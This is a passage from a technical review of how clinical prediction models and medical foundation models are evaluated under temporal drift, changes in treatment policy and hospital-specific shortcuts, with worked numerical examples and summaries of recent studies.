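The second step matters because pretraining data can extend later than the labelled data, as they did for Lang1. If the probe's training data end in 2018 but the pretraining data continue to 2022, the pretrained model has already learned how COVID-19 codes relate to other diagnoses, and this affects how it represents a patient from 2020. Guo and colleagues prevented this by removing every encounter outside the pretraining years, even for patients whose care continued. They also kept validation and test patients out of pretraining.

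The third step is easy to overlook when outcomes take years. *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)* (Elayan, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) studies a conventional regression model that predicts whether patients with COPD will survive for five years. The training patients were diagnosed up to 19 September 2012, and the test patients between the next day and the end of 2014. The model could not have been finished before September 2017, when the last training patients completed their five years. A hospital that adopted it then would have used it on patients diagnosed at least five years after the last training patients, while the test covers a gap of just over two years.

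Testing a model on successive periods can show whether its performance changes gradually or suddenly. In *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records*, a study of models that use diagnosis codes, performance declined slightly over time and then dropped sharply in October 2015, when American hospitals switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10 codes. A single figure for all later years would have hidden the date of the drop, which is the best clue to its cause. For the same reason, *Beyond P-Values* (2026) argues that evaluators should report how calibration changes over time, including how long each unstable period lasts and how severe it is.

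The result can also depend on the cut-off year. *A Domain-Structured Ensemble Framework for Perioperative Outcome Prediction* (2026) describes a model of surgical outcomes trained on data from 2010 to 2017 and tested on data from 2018 to 2021, with further tests at cut-offs from 2016 to 2019. Retraining a conventional model for each cut-off takes little compute, but a foundation model would need to be pretrained again each time.

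Comparing a model with one trained on newer data helps explain why its performance has declined. Suppose a model's AUROC falls from 0.80 in its training years to 0.75 in 2020. If a model trained on 2020 data also reaches only 0.75, the patients have probably become harder to rank, and retraining would not help. If the newer model reaches 0.80, the older one relies on relationships that have since changed. Guo and colleagues trained such a comparison model for every year from 2013 to 2021. However, a model trained on a single year learns from fewer patients, so this comparison can understate how outdated the older model is.

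### Shifted dates and overlapping databases

Public databases often alter dates to protect patients. MIMIC-IV shifts all of a patient's dates by the same random amount, which preserves the intervals between events but hides the real year. If an evaluator sorts patients by the recorded dates and trains on the earlier half, the result is close to a random split. This apparent temporal test will probably show no drift, even if drift occurred at the hospital.

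MIMIC-IV gives a three-year band for each patient, which allows a rough temporal split. Dates in the Stanford data that Guo and colleagues used are shifted less, by up to 30 days. This blurs the boundary between two periods but matters little when each period lasts several years.

Databases can also have patients in common. MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV share patients admitted between 2008 and 2012, so a model trained on the first and tested on all of the second would be tested on some of its training patients. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by keeping only the MIMIC-IV patients in the 2014–2016 and 2017–2019 bands. It had to exclude the 2011–2013 band because MIMIC-III ends partway through it.

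They then applied a model trained on MIMIC-III to these later patients without retraining it. The model sorts each measurement into a bin, and they kept the bin boundaries from MIMIC-III. New boundaries would have changed the meaning of the model's inputs. The AUROC for death in hospital was 0.861 on MIMIC-III test patients and 0.864 on the later ones. Both databases come from the same hospital, so this tests the model only across time.

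The overlap can also be removed by restricting MIMIC-III. In *Sign-Constrained Intervention Effects for Domain-Generalizable ICU World Models*, Xu, Konz and colleagues (2026) kept only the MIMIC-III intensive-care records from 2001 to 2008, when the hospital still used an older charting system. These records share no patients or years with the study's MIMIC-IV data.

*Repeated-Measure Leakage, Distribution Shift, and Reliability under Partial Observation* (Subramanian, 2026) measures how much such overlap can make a model look more accurate than it is. The study used recordings of the forces under the feet of 165 people as they walked to train and test models that forecast the signal a fraction of a second ahead. With a random split, one neural network had a normalised error of 0.123. The error rose to 0.139 when no part of the signal appeared in both training and test data, and to 0.196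 when every person in the test data was new to the model.

Subramanian also looked at 54 people who had been recorded more than once. Training on one recording of a person reduced the network's error on a new recording of the same person from 0.218 to 0.156. People walk in distinctive ways, so the effect may be smaller for hospital records.

A hospital will also use its model on returning patients, so removing them all from a temporal test makes the test less realistic. An evaluator can report results for new and returning patients separately.

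### An early foundation model over nine years

Guo and colleagues tested an earlier and smaller version of CLMBR, the Stanford model that the multi-centre study later transferred to Toronto. They pretrained it on records from 2009 to 2012 and trained logistic regression probes on inpatients from the same years. They tested the probes on held-out patients from 2009–2012, 2013–2016 and 2017–2021.

The four tasks were death in hospital, a stay of at least seven days, readmission within 30 days and transfer to intensive care. For comparison, they trained a logistic regression on simpler features that record which diagnoses, drugs, procedures and test results each patient had, and roughly when. The table shows how much AUROC fell from its 2009–2012 value.

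| Task | Later period | Foundation model with probe | Count-based model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay of at least seven days | Average over 2013–2021 | 1.3% | 4.5% |
| Transfer to intensive care | 2017–2021 | 3.3% | 8.0% |
| Readmission within 30 days | 2017–2021 | 7.3% | 4.4% |

Their main result is that performance fell by an average of 3% for the foundation model and 7% for the count-based model after five to nine years. This average covers only the tasks they identify as clearly declining, long stays and transfers to intensive care. On readmission, the foundation model declined more than the count-based model. Averaging the 2017–2021 figures for intensive care and readmission gives falls of 5.3% and 6.2%, a much smaller advantage for the foundation model. The foundation model ranked patients better than the count-based model in every period for the other three tasks, but not for readmission.

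The calibration results were mixed, and Guo and colleagues warn that the foundation model could be worse calibrated than the count-based one. On data from 2017–2021, its probes were also worse calibrated for long stays and deaths than neural networks trained on those tasks without pretraining. Pretraining therefore helped preserve the ranking of patients but did not reliably keep their predicted probabilities calibrated.

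They measured calibration with the absolute calibration error, which resembles the ICI but uses a logistic regression instead of a smoothed curve. Like the ICI, it does not capture the direction of the error, so it cannot show whether the probabilities became too high, too low or too extreme. These problems need different corrections.

In another experiment, Guo and colleagues varied the number of pretraining patients from 36,000 to 1.8 million and tested on patients from 2020 and 2021. Ranking improved with more pretraining patients for the transformer version of the model. However, the largest pretraining set ran to 2019 and the smallest ended in 2012, so the improvement may partly come from more recent data. Calibration again showed no consistent trend.

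These models had at most 42 million parameters and came from a single health system, so the results may not apply to much larger models such as Comet. Yeo and colleagues found that AUROC stayed almost the same in their later test, but they did not report calibration for the later patients.

### Drift in average risk

Reporting calibration over time can reveal that a model's predictions are off on average, as in the COPD validation. In the later patients, the model had an AUROC of 0.793 and a calibration slope of 0.994, but on average it predicted worse outcomes than occurred.

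| Later patients | Number | AUROC | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept | Predicted survival | Observed survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All English regions | 10,907 | 0.793 | 0.994 | 0.283 | 76% | 79% |
| London | 1,492 | 0.803 | 0.934 | 0.455 | 75% | 81% |
| North East | 235 | 0.786 | 1.010 | 0.001 | 75% | 75% |

The model predicts survival, so a positive intercept means it underestimates survival. Because the slope is so close to 1, a hospital could correct most of the error by changing only the intercept.

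For the London and North East rows, Elayan and colleagues refitted the model without patients from the region being tested, so these tests change both the place and the period. London had the largest error, at almost six percentage points. The North East seems to have had no drift, but with only 235 patients, the test could not rule out the national drift, which falls within its interval of −0.25 to 0.34.

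Models fitted using the later patients also had an AUROC of about 0.79, so the older model ranked patients as well as an updated one. Elayan and colleagues then fitted a model only to patients diagnosed from 2010 to September 2012, the most recent part of the original training data. It underestimated survival in the later patients by less than one percentage point, compared with 3.0 points for the model fitted to all the original training data. Most of the error therefore seems to come from the older training patients, although Elayan and colleagues caution that chance could explain some of the difference.

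Other conventional models have drifted in similar ways. The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes seven models of acute kidney injury that kept their discrimination over nine years while their calibration worsened, partly because the frequency of the injury and its relation to the predictors changed. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) reports that a cardiovascular model increasingly overestimated risk at later dates, though not by much. This matches a long decline in cardiovascular disease in UK primary care.

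### The treatment behind a prediction

Better treatment may be one reason survival in COPD has improved. Outcomes in health records reflect the treatment patients received, so a model trained on them predicts risk under the treatment practices of the hospitals that supplied its data.

Suppose that doctors choose treatments using only the features $x$ that the model sees, apart from chance. Let $\pi(t \mid x)$ be the share of patients with those features who receive treatment $t$, and let $r_t(x)$ be their risk if they receive it. The risk under the treatment policy $\pi$ is then:

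$$P_\pi(Y=1 \mid x) = \sum_t \pi(t \mid x)\, r_t(x)$$

Suppose a group of patients has a 40% risk without a drug and a 20% risk with it. If the training hospital gives the drug to half of them, a calibrated model predicts 30%. At a hospital that gives it to 90% of them, the real risk is 22%. The patients are the same and the drug works equally well, but the model overestimates their risk by eight percentage points. Van Amsterdam's calibration theorem does not guarantee calibration here, because the risk for a given set of features has changed.

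A model can also change the treatment policy. In the earlier prognosis example, hospital A has 200 high-risk patients with a 40% risk and 800 low-risk patients with a 5% risk, and the model predicts both risks correctly. Suppose the hospital starts using the model and doctors give every high-risk patient an extra treatment that halves their risk.

| Measure | Before use | After use |
|---|---|---|
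| High-risk patients with the outcome | 80 of 200 | 40 of 200 |
| Low-risk patients with the outcome | 40 of 800 | 40 of 800 |
| Average predicted risk | 12% | 12% |
| Observed frequency | 12% | 8% |
| Calibration slope | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| AUROC | 0.765 | 0.663 |

The model has helped prevent 40 bad outcomes, yet it now looks worse on every measure. An evaluator might attribute the slope of 0.61 to overfitting by the original developers. A more effective treatment would make the results look even worse. If it reduced the high-risk patients' risk to 5%, AUROC would be 0.5.

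Recalibrating the model on these patients could undo the benefit. The recalibrated model would predict a 20% risk for the high-risk patients. If doctors only treat patients whose predicted risk is at least 30%, they would stop treating this group, and its actual risk would return to 40%. The 40% prediction is correct without the treatment and the 20% prediction is correct with it, so anyone who reads a prediction needs to know which treatment policy it assumes.

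### Self-fulfilling prophecies

The opposite can happen when a bad prognosis leads doctors to withhold treatment. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* describes this as a prediction that people find credible enough to act on, and that comes true because of how they act.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can harm patients and still discriminate well after deployment. In an invented example, a hospital gives an intensive treatment to all 1,000 patients with some disease. Of these, 200 have a severe form, with a 60% risk of death with the treatment and 90% without it. The other 800 have a 20% risk of death with the treatment. The model correctly predicts the 60% and 20% risks under treatment.

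The hospital then withholds the treatment from anyone with a predicted risk of at least 50%. Now 180 of the 200 severe patients die, 60 more than before. But AUROC rises from 0.66 to 0.75, because the risks of the two groups are further apart. An evaluator who monitored only AUROC would conclude that the model had improved.

A calibration check would reveal a problem at first, because the model predicts a 60% risk of death for a group in which 90% die. But if the developers refit the model on the new data, it will predict 90%. It will then be well calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.75, and its predictions will seem to confirm that treating the severe patients is futile.

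*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a realistic example in which a hospital uses a model to decide who receives ECMO (a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body) and excludes patients with a predicted survival below 10%. If this rule excludes people who have had a stem-cell transplant, their survival may fall further. Even if ECMO later improves enough to help them, the hospital's data will not show the benefit, because none of them receive the treatment.

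Van Amsterdam and colleagues also argue that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions. If the outcome is as frequent at each predicted risk as it was before deployment, decisions made with the model have not changed outcomes on average. This argument applies only to decisions meant to change the predicted outcome. A ward manager who plans beds using predicted lengths of stay, for example, benefits from a model that stays well calibrated.

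No performance measure can detect some self-fulfilling prophecies. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that a prediction may change how an outcome comes about without changing the outcome. For example, a patient who would have died anyway may die after doctors withdraw treatment because of a poor prognosis. The prediction was right, but it is no longer possible to tell from the record whether the treatment would have failed.

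To detect these effects, an evaluator needs outcomes that the model did not influence. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to influenced outcomes and looking for patients whose doctors had no AI prediction or treated them even though the AI predicted a poor outcome. But doctors who treat despite such a prediction may have seen signs of recovery that are not in the record, so these patients may do better than others with the same prediction. Running the model for a trial period without showing anyone its predictions gives a cleaner comparison, but only for the treatment policy of that period.

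### Testing the response to changed treatment

Some models accept a planned treatment as an input, and doctors might use them to ask what would happen at a higher dose. Health records are poor evidence for this question because sicker patients receive more treatment. Vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, go to patients whose pressure is falling, so in the records the drugs are associated with low pressure and death. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication. A model that learns this association can predict accurately as long as doctors prescribe as before, but still give the wrong answer about a different dose.

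*Auditing Black-Box Trends* proposes the Causal Hallucination Score, which measures how far a foundation model's predictions under a changed treatment differ from those of a reference model that adjusts for who tends to receive the treatment. The study applied the score to two general-purpose forecasting models, Lag-Llama and Chronos-T5. Both predicted well, but when prompted directly they associated vasopressors with higher mortality.

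The score is only as reliable as the reference model, which also learns from observational data. If doctors responded to signs missing from the records, the adjustment will be incomplete. The reference model's estimated benefit was also tiny (0.005), although it passed a check with a second estimation method and a placebo test. The result is good evidence that the two forecasters reproduce the bias in the records, but weaker evidence about the true effect of the drugs.

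Xu and colleagues compared several models that predict a patient's next vital signs from earlier measurements and planned treatments. They divided intensive-care stays in MIMIC-IV into groups, then trained the models on one group and tested them on the others. They made one division by era and others by dose, separating the quarter of treated stays with the lowest doses of vasopressors or sedatives from the quarter with the highest. The table gives the root mean squared error, where lower is better.

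| Model | In-distribution | New era | Different vasopressor dosing | Different sedative dosing | Correct direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the last measurement | 10.57 | 10.86 | 10.83 | 10.91 | – |
| Chronos-2 | 8.88 | 8.86 | 11.70 | 11.35 | 41% |
| Causal Transformer | 9.08 | 9.05 | 10.45 | 10.28 | 63% |
| PhysioWorld without drug rules | 7.95 | 9.46 | 11.15 | 11.60 | 46% |
| PhysioWorld | 7.95 | 8.15 | 9.42 | 9.21 | 86% |

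The last column comes from a separate test in which Xu and colleagues set the doses to zero and checked whether the predicted vital signs moved in the direction expected from pharmacology. For example, predicted blood pressure should fall if a patient stops receiving a vasopressor. Chronos-2, a pretrained forecaster from the same family as Chronos-T5, predicted the correct direction in 41% of cases, compared with 63% for the Causal Transformer, which adjusts for how doctors choose treatments.

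PhysioWorld, Xu and colleagues' own model, makes each prediction twice, once with the recorded doses and once with the doses set to zero, and treats the difference as the effect of the drugs. It then checks this effect against 70 rules about whether 28 drugs raise or lower particular vital signs, and removes the effect if it has the wrong sign. The model learns the size of an effect from the data, not from the rules.

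Xu and colleagues could not have derived these rules from the record alone. When they estimated the directions from the training data, the estimates matched pharmacology for only 48% of the 70 pairs, about the rate expected by chance. The model did worse with all the rules reversed than with no rules, so its improvement comes from the pharmacology and not simply from the extra constraint.

The comparison has three weaknesses. Patients who need high doses are usually sicker, so the dosing groups differ in more than treatment practice. The in-distribution models trained on the full training set, while the others trained on smaller groups, which probably accounts for some of the added error. The direction test uses the same rules that Xu and colleagues built into PhysioWorld, so PhysioWorld's 86% is less informative than the other models' low scores.

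Even so, the results show why a temporal test cannot establish that a model responds correctly to treatment. Chronos-2 had a lower error than the Causal Transformer on both familiar patients and patients from a new era, so an evaluator with only those two tests would have chosen it. Under different vasopressor dosing, Chronos-2 did worse than repeating the last measurement, and the Causal Transformer did better.

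A low prediction error does not show that a model uses the dose. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier study of 81 models of sepsis patients, in which setting the recorded doses to zero or randomly shuffling them barely changed the prediction error.

A test at another hospital has the same limitation. Doctors almost everywhere give vasopressors to patients whose blood pressure is falling, so a high dose is a sign of severe illness at the new hospital too. Like the metformin prescription, the dose may predict well everywhere without showing what changing it would do. Subramanian similarly treats tests on new patients and under distribution shift as prerequisites for claims about interventions, not as evidence for them.

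Testing those claims requires data in which treatment changed for reasons unrelated to how ill the patients were. A randomised trial is the best source, but a drug shortage or a sudden change in guidelines can also help if the patients before and after it are otherwise similar. An evaluator can then give the model both treatment policies and compare the predicted difference in outcomes with the observed one.

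## Testing whether a model relies on shortcuts

A model that relies on a shortcut can pass a test at another hospital if the shortcut works there too. For example, if doctors at two hospitals order lactate measurements only when they suspect sepsis, a model that predicts sepsis from the presence of an order will do well at both until ordering practices change at one of them.

To test whether a model relies on a suspected shortcut, evaluators change the shortcut and measure how the model responds. Few developers of foundation models seem to do this. In *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025) examined more than 50 models and found no robustness assessment for 31.4% of them. The most common evidence of robustness was consistent performance across several datasets, which developers gave for 33.3% of the models. Xian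 and colleagues do not consider this a guarantee, because the relationships between the datasets are usually unknown.

### Writing a specification

Xian and colleagues propose that each task should have a robustness specification, which lists the realistic changes that evaluators need to test. It connects each cause of degradation to the performance measure that needs protection. To turn an entry into a test that a model can fail, the evaluator also has to decide how much loss is acceptable. An entry for a model that detects tumours on pathology slides might read:

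- Realistic change: the laboratory replaces its slide scanner.
- Response that should stay constant: the predicted probability of tumour when staff scan the same slide on both machines.
- Tolerated loss: AUROC falls by no more than 0.01, and the probability changes by more than five percentage points on no more than 2% of slides.

Tests should change the input in ways that a hospital could plausibly encounter. Security researchers often search for the most damaging input within a mathematical limit, such as a maximum number of edited characters, but Xian and colleagues note that these inputs may not resemble any seen in practice. Their example, for an assistant that writes MRI reports, covers scanners from the four largest vendors, common imaging artefacts and requests about images that are not MRI scans. They also allow the assistant to refuse when the image quality is too low, so the correct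 response may change when the input does.

A model that gives every patient the same risk would pass any test of whether its predictions stay constant, so the evaluator should report AUROC and calibration alongside the test results.

The table summarises four designs for testing a suspected shortcut.

| Design | Input | Procedure | Output | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital-identity probe | Representations of patients from several hospitals | Train a probe to predict the hospital | Accuracy of the hospital prediction | The clinical classifier may not use this information |
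| Source-confounding test | Labelled patients from at least two hospitals | Change the association between hospital and outcome from training to test | Performance at each strength of association | It misses shortcuts that the hospitals share |
| Subgroup specificity test | Patients without the outcome, with and without another condition | Apply the same threshold to both groups | Specificity in each group | The groups may differ in other ways |
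| Cue-removal test | Patients whose data contain the suspected cue | Remove or edit the cue and run the model again | Change in each patient's prediction | The edited case may be unrealistic |

### Predicting the hospital from the representation

A hospital-identity probe is a classifier trained on the foundation model's representations to predict which hospital each image or record came from. High accuracy on held-out patients means the representations contain information about the hospital. As in other tests, all of a patient's images should stay on the same side of the train-test split. The hospitals should also contribute the same mixture of diseases, or the probe could infer the hospital from the diagnosis.

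de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten models on 2,000 image patches from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection. The patches covered five cancer types and five medical centres. With the representation from a model called Phikon-v2, logistic regression identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy but the cancer type with only 83.0%. For UNI, another pathology model, the figures were 95.6% and 71.3%.

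They also introduced a robustness index, which compares how strongly cancer type and medical centre shape the representation. For each patch $i$, they found the 50 patches with the most similar representations. They then counted how many of these neighbours had the same cancer type ($a_i$) and how many came from the same centre ($b_i$). The index divides the first total by the second, over all $n$ patches:

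$$R = \frac{a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_n}{b_1 + b_2 + \dots + b_n}$$

The index was 0.74 for Phikon-v2, 0.88 for UNI and 1.2 for Virchow2, the only model above 1. In this dataset, a representation with no information about cancer type or centre would score about 1, because a random neighbour is equally likely to share a patch's cancer type or its centre. A representation that grouped patches perfectly by cancer type, regardless of centre, would score about 4. Virchow2's representation is therefore still far from independent of the centre.

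To see whether this information caused errors, de Jong and colleagues used a classifier that gives each patch the most common cancer type among its neighbours. When the classifier was wrong, they checked which centre the neighbours with the wrong cancer type came from. By chance, one in five would have come from the patch's own centre. For Phikon-v2, the closest of these neighbours came from the same centre in more than 95% of cases.

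This is good evidence that information about the hospital misleads a similarity-based classifier. It is weaker evidence that the same information misleads a logistic regression probe, which can give little weight to the parts of the representation that identify the hospital.

In June 2026, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues published a larger benchmark, PathoROB, in *Nature Communications*. It has about 100,000 patches from 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that took part, the 20 foundation models they tested contained enough information to identify the hospital a patch came from with 88% to 98% accuracy. All 20 had robustness deficits, but larger models with more diverse training data did better, as did models that combine images with text. In one example, a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because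 the patch came from a hospital it associated with healthy tissue.

PathoROB uses a new robustness index, so its scores are not comparable with the ratios above. Model rankings may still be fairly stable across datasets. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) ranked 20 models with a different measure on three benchmarks and found a rank correlation of about 0.90.

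Information that identifies a hospital can be clinically relevant rather than a technical artefact. A probe could easily distinguish a children's hospital from a general one by the patients' ages, which a clinical model needs to know. The evaluator can reduce this problem by matching patients on age, diagnosis and severity before training the probe, but can't match them on unrecorded differences.

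### Changing the association between hospital and outcome

A source-confounding test can show whether the classifier uses hospital information. The evaluator selects training patients so that the outcome is more common at one hospital than at another, then tests the classifier on groups in which hospital and outcome are associated differently. The evaluator keeps each hospital's share of the patients and the overall outcome frequency constant, so neither can explain a change in performance.

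Suppose hospitals A and B each supply half of the patients, and 80% of A's training patients have the outcome but only 20% of B's do. A classifier learns to use the hospital as a clue. It correctly classifies 95% of patients who have the usual result for their hospital, but only 70% of the others.

| Patients with the outcome at A and B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 80% and 20%, as in training | 90% |
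| 50% and 50% | 82.5% |
| 20% and 80% | 75% |

A random split would show only the 90% figure. The three rows differ only in the number of patients in each combination of hospital and outcome, and the classifier's error rates within each combination stay the same.

*Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts* (Ding, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) was an early application to foundation models. The study trained classifiers to detect signs of drug abuse in clinical notes about chronic pain patients at the University of Washington and intensive-care patients in MIMIC-III. It measured the association between source and outcome by a ratio $\alpha$, the outcome frequency in one source divided by its frequency in the other. In the main experiment, $\alpha$ was about one third in training and varied in testing.

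Ding and colleagues then fitted a line relating the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of ranking, to the logarithm of $\alpha$ in the test data. A slope of zero would mean that performance did not depend on the association. When 72% of all notes had the outcome, the slope's absolute value was 0.028 for Sentence-BERT, a language model that represents whole sentences, 0.013 for the smallest version of Llama 2, and 0.016 for a simple record of which words each note contained. In the abstract, they credit the foundation models with some built-in robustness, but in the results they conclude that these models had no innate advantage over the word record.

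Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, turned this procedure into software. They trained classifiers on data in which the outcome was about four times as common in one source as in the other, then reversed this ratio for the main test. In that test, accuracy in the group where each classifier did worst was 0.83 for detecting drug abuse and 0.37 for predicting death from MIMIC-III notes.

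Performance on held-out data with the original association between source and outcome did not reliably predict performance after the association was reversed, even among classifiers that differed only in their random seed. When Tan and colleagues discarded training notes until source and outcome were unrelated, accuracy after the reversal rose from 0.37 to 0.47 for death and from 0.83 to 0.87 for drug abuse. Accuracy improved despite the smaller training set, so the association caused part of the error.

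Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues ran a similar test on six pathology foundation models in *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026). For each of four classification tasks, they used slides from two centres and trained classifiers at five strengths of association between class and centre. These ranged from no association to all the slides of one class coming from one centre. Class and centre were always unrelated in the test slides.

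Accuracy generally fell as the association between disease and centre grew stronger, which shows that the classifiers used centre information, but the size of the decline varied greatly. CONCH and KEEP, two models pretrained on images and text, stayed accurate at distinguishing two types of breast cancer even when the association was strong. At the strongest setting, the training labels do not distinguish disease from centre, so accuracy at that setting mostly shows which of the two a classifier learns more easily. The intermediate settings are closer to what a hospital would encounter.

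Carretero and colleagues score each model by its average accuracy across the five settings, calculated as the area under a curve. A score of 60% can mean that a model stayed at 60% throughout, or that it fell steadily from 80% to 40%. KEEP's representation was among the least dominated by centre, yet KEEP scored lowest of the six models at detecting cancer in lymph nodes with the simpler of two methods for combining patches. The average doesn't show whether KEEP relied on the centre or was just poor at the task.

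Applying ComBat, a statistical method that removes average differences between centres from the representation, lowered the score in 34 of 48 comparisons. This may be because subtracting a centre's average can also remove information about disease.

A source-confounding test on two hospitals can't detect a shortcut that works the same way at both. For the lactate example, the evaluator needs to vary the association between lactate orders and sepsis instead, perhaps by selecting test patients so that orders are equally common with and without sepsis. This requires enough patients with unusual combinations, such as sepsis without a lactate order. Those patients may also have milder disease that is harder to detect, which could explain some of the fall in performance.

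### Comparing groups of patients without the outcome

A model can also mistake a similar condition for the outcome. To test for this, the evaluator divides patients without the outcome by whether they have the similar condition and compares the model's specificity in the two groups. The outcome frequency is zero in both groups and the threshold is the same, so neither can explain a difference in specificity.

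*Beyond Calibration* (Raythatha, Ye and colleagues, 2026) applied this design to CT scans of patients with abdominal injuries. The outcome was bowel injury, which affected 2.3% of the 3,147 training patients. The study compared two foundation models with three models trained specifically for such injuries. One foundation model, MedCLIP, compares scans with written descriptions and had no training on this task. The other, RadDINO, used a logistic regression probe.

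The main test set had 42 patients with a bowel injury and 58 with an injury to another organ, such as the liver, but not to the bowel. Another 50 patients had no abdominal disease or injury.

| Model | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity, no abdominal disease | Specificity, other organ injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | 0.64 | 91% | 84% | 33% |
| RadDINO | 0.68 | 79% | 100% | 50% |
| Convolutional network | 0.64 | 74% | 96% | 55% |
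| Transformer | 0.58 | 43% | 100% | 76% |
| Competition-winning ensemble | 0.64 | 41% | 100% | 88% |

The specificity of both foundation models was about 50 percentage points lower among patients with an injury to another organ. A low outcome frequency cannot explain this difference. Raythatha and colleagues suggest that the models detect an abnormality in the abdomen but cannot identify which organ is injured.

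They also conclude that foundation models are more susceptible to this confusion than task-specific models, but the evidence for this is weaker. The models whose specificity fell most also had the highest sensitivity, so they may just have used lower thresholds. AUROC does not depend on the threshold. Every patient without a bowel injury in the main test set had another organ injury, so AUROC here measures how well a model distinguishes patients with a bowel injury from patients with only other organ injuries. The foundation models did at least as well on this measure as the task-specific models, although the AUROC intervals are wide (0.57 to 0.79 for RadDINO).

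The 50 patients without abdominal disease had a mean age of 53, compared with 40 in the main test set, and fewer of them were men. They also came from the training data, which may have raised specificity for every model except MedCLIP.

A model's expected performance in practice depends on the mix of patients. Raythatha and colleagues estimate that only about 3% of the foundation models' positive results would be correct at the natural frequency of bowel injury. Their estimate uses the models' specificity among patients with other organ injuries. If half of the patients without a bowel injury had no abdominal disease, RadDINO's specificity would be 75% and about 7% of its positive results would be correct.

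### Removing or editing a suspected cue

The most direct way to test whether a model relies on a suspected cue is to change that cue and leave the rest of the patient's data alone. Bedi, Fries and Shah, for example, include discharge codes in their proposed shortcut audits. To test a code, the evaluator replaces or deletes it, runs the model again and compares the two predictions for each patient. In the invented melanoma example, erasing the dermatologist's mark would lower the predicted risk from 67% to 5%. The test does not require outcome labels, so a hospital can run it before it knows what happened to the patients.

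In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested how much a model that predicts acute kidney injury depended on signals such as the timing of blood tests. Doctors diagnose this injury from creatinine, which they usually measure in a routine set of morning blood tests. If a patient needs closer monitoring, they may order extra tests at other times. The timing of a test can therefore reveal how worried the doctors are, and that relation may differ at another hospital. To test the model, D'Amour and colleagues changed the times in the records it used, among other edits.

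They caution that these signals are partly physiological. Kidney function varies over the day, and the other results in a set of blood tests contain information about the patient. Some change in the prediction may therefore be justified, and the tolerance set in the specification should allow for it.

An edit can also create a record that would never occur. Deleting a discharge code, for example, may leave a hospital stay that never ends. A foundation model pretrained on complete records could then change its prediction because the sequence is unusual, even if it does not rely on the code. Replacing the code with another plausible one reduces this problem. The evaluator can also make a similar edit to an irrelevant code and check whether the prediction changes as much.

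The opposite error, missing a shortcut the model uses, can occur when the same information appears elsewhere. A discharge note may describe where the patient went, so deleting the code could have little effect on a model that relies heavily on the destination. The evaluator would need to remove both the code and the description.

For pathology images, evaluators can change the staining or scanner while keeping the tissue the same. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* (Schoenpflug, van den Berg et al., 2026) simulates staining changes towards measured targets, so evaluators can attribute a drop in performance to a known property of the stain. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) applied 11 clinically realistic changes to images and found that 12 pathology foundation models were more robust than conventional image models. The largest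 models were not consistently better than medium-sized ones.

*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* reports controlled staining and scanning experiments on soft-tissue tumours. Several foundation models, including Virchow, were encouragingly robust, especially when the training data included a few slides with varied staining. De Jong and colleagues had given Virchow a robustness index of 0.93, meaning its representation reflected the medical centre slightly more than the cancer type. The tasks differ, but the results are compatible because a classifier can perform well even when its representation strongly encodes the hospital.

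### Testing each trained version

A stress test result applies to one trained model, and retraining the model can change the result. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned a model ten times to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina, changing only the random seed. AUROC varied more between the ten versions on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test set. The smaller number of test images from the new camera (287, compared with 3,712 in the standard set) did not fully explain the extra variation.

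D'Amour and colleagues also compared the calibration of two of the versions. Their calibration curves were nearly identical on each of the four familiar camera types but markedly different on the new one. A hospital could not have used the in-distribution results to decide which version to choose.

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that perform equally well on held-out data but may behave differently elsewhere. In that case, a model that avoids a shortcut may do as well on held-out data as one that uses it, so a developer can train several versions and use stress tests to choose between them without losing in-distribution performance. The lactate shortcut is a different problem if it improves held-out performance, because training then favours models that use it.

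With a foundation model, some of this variation can come from pretraining. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT, a language model, five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times. When the models had to work out whom a pronoun referred to, those from the same pretraining run tended to rely on gender stereotypes to a similar degree. A hospital that trains many probes on a single downloaded model could therefore find that they all rely on the same shortcut.

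## Whether calibration in many hospitals, or training for invariance, predicts success at a new one

Most stress tests require the evaluator to already suspect a particular shortcut. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) proposes a check that does not, which is to test whether the same predicted risk corresponds to the same observed frequency at every hospital. In the paper's example, a classifier gives some patients a 0.9 probability of being ill, but 85% of these patients are ill at one hospital and 95% at another. If each hospital supplies half of them, 90% of the pooled group is ill and the pooled calibration curve looks perfect at that point. The prediction is still wrong at both hospitals, so the classifier may rely on a relation that differs between them.

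### Calibration in every environment

A model $f$ is calibrated in every environment if, for each environment $e$ and each prediction $\alpha$ that the model gives there:

$$P(Y=1 \mid f(X)=\alpha,\, E=e) = \alpha$$

This is moderate calibration, checked in each hospital separately. An invariant classifier meets a weaker condition. The observed frequency at each prediction has to be the same in every environment, but it doesn't have to equal the prediction:

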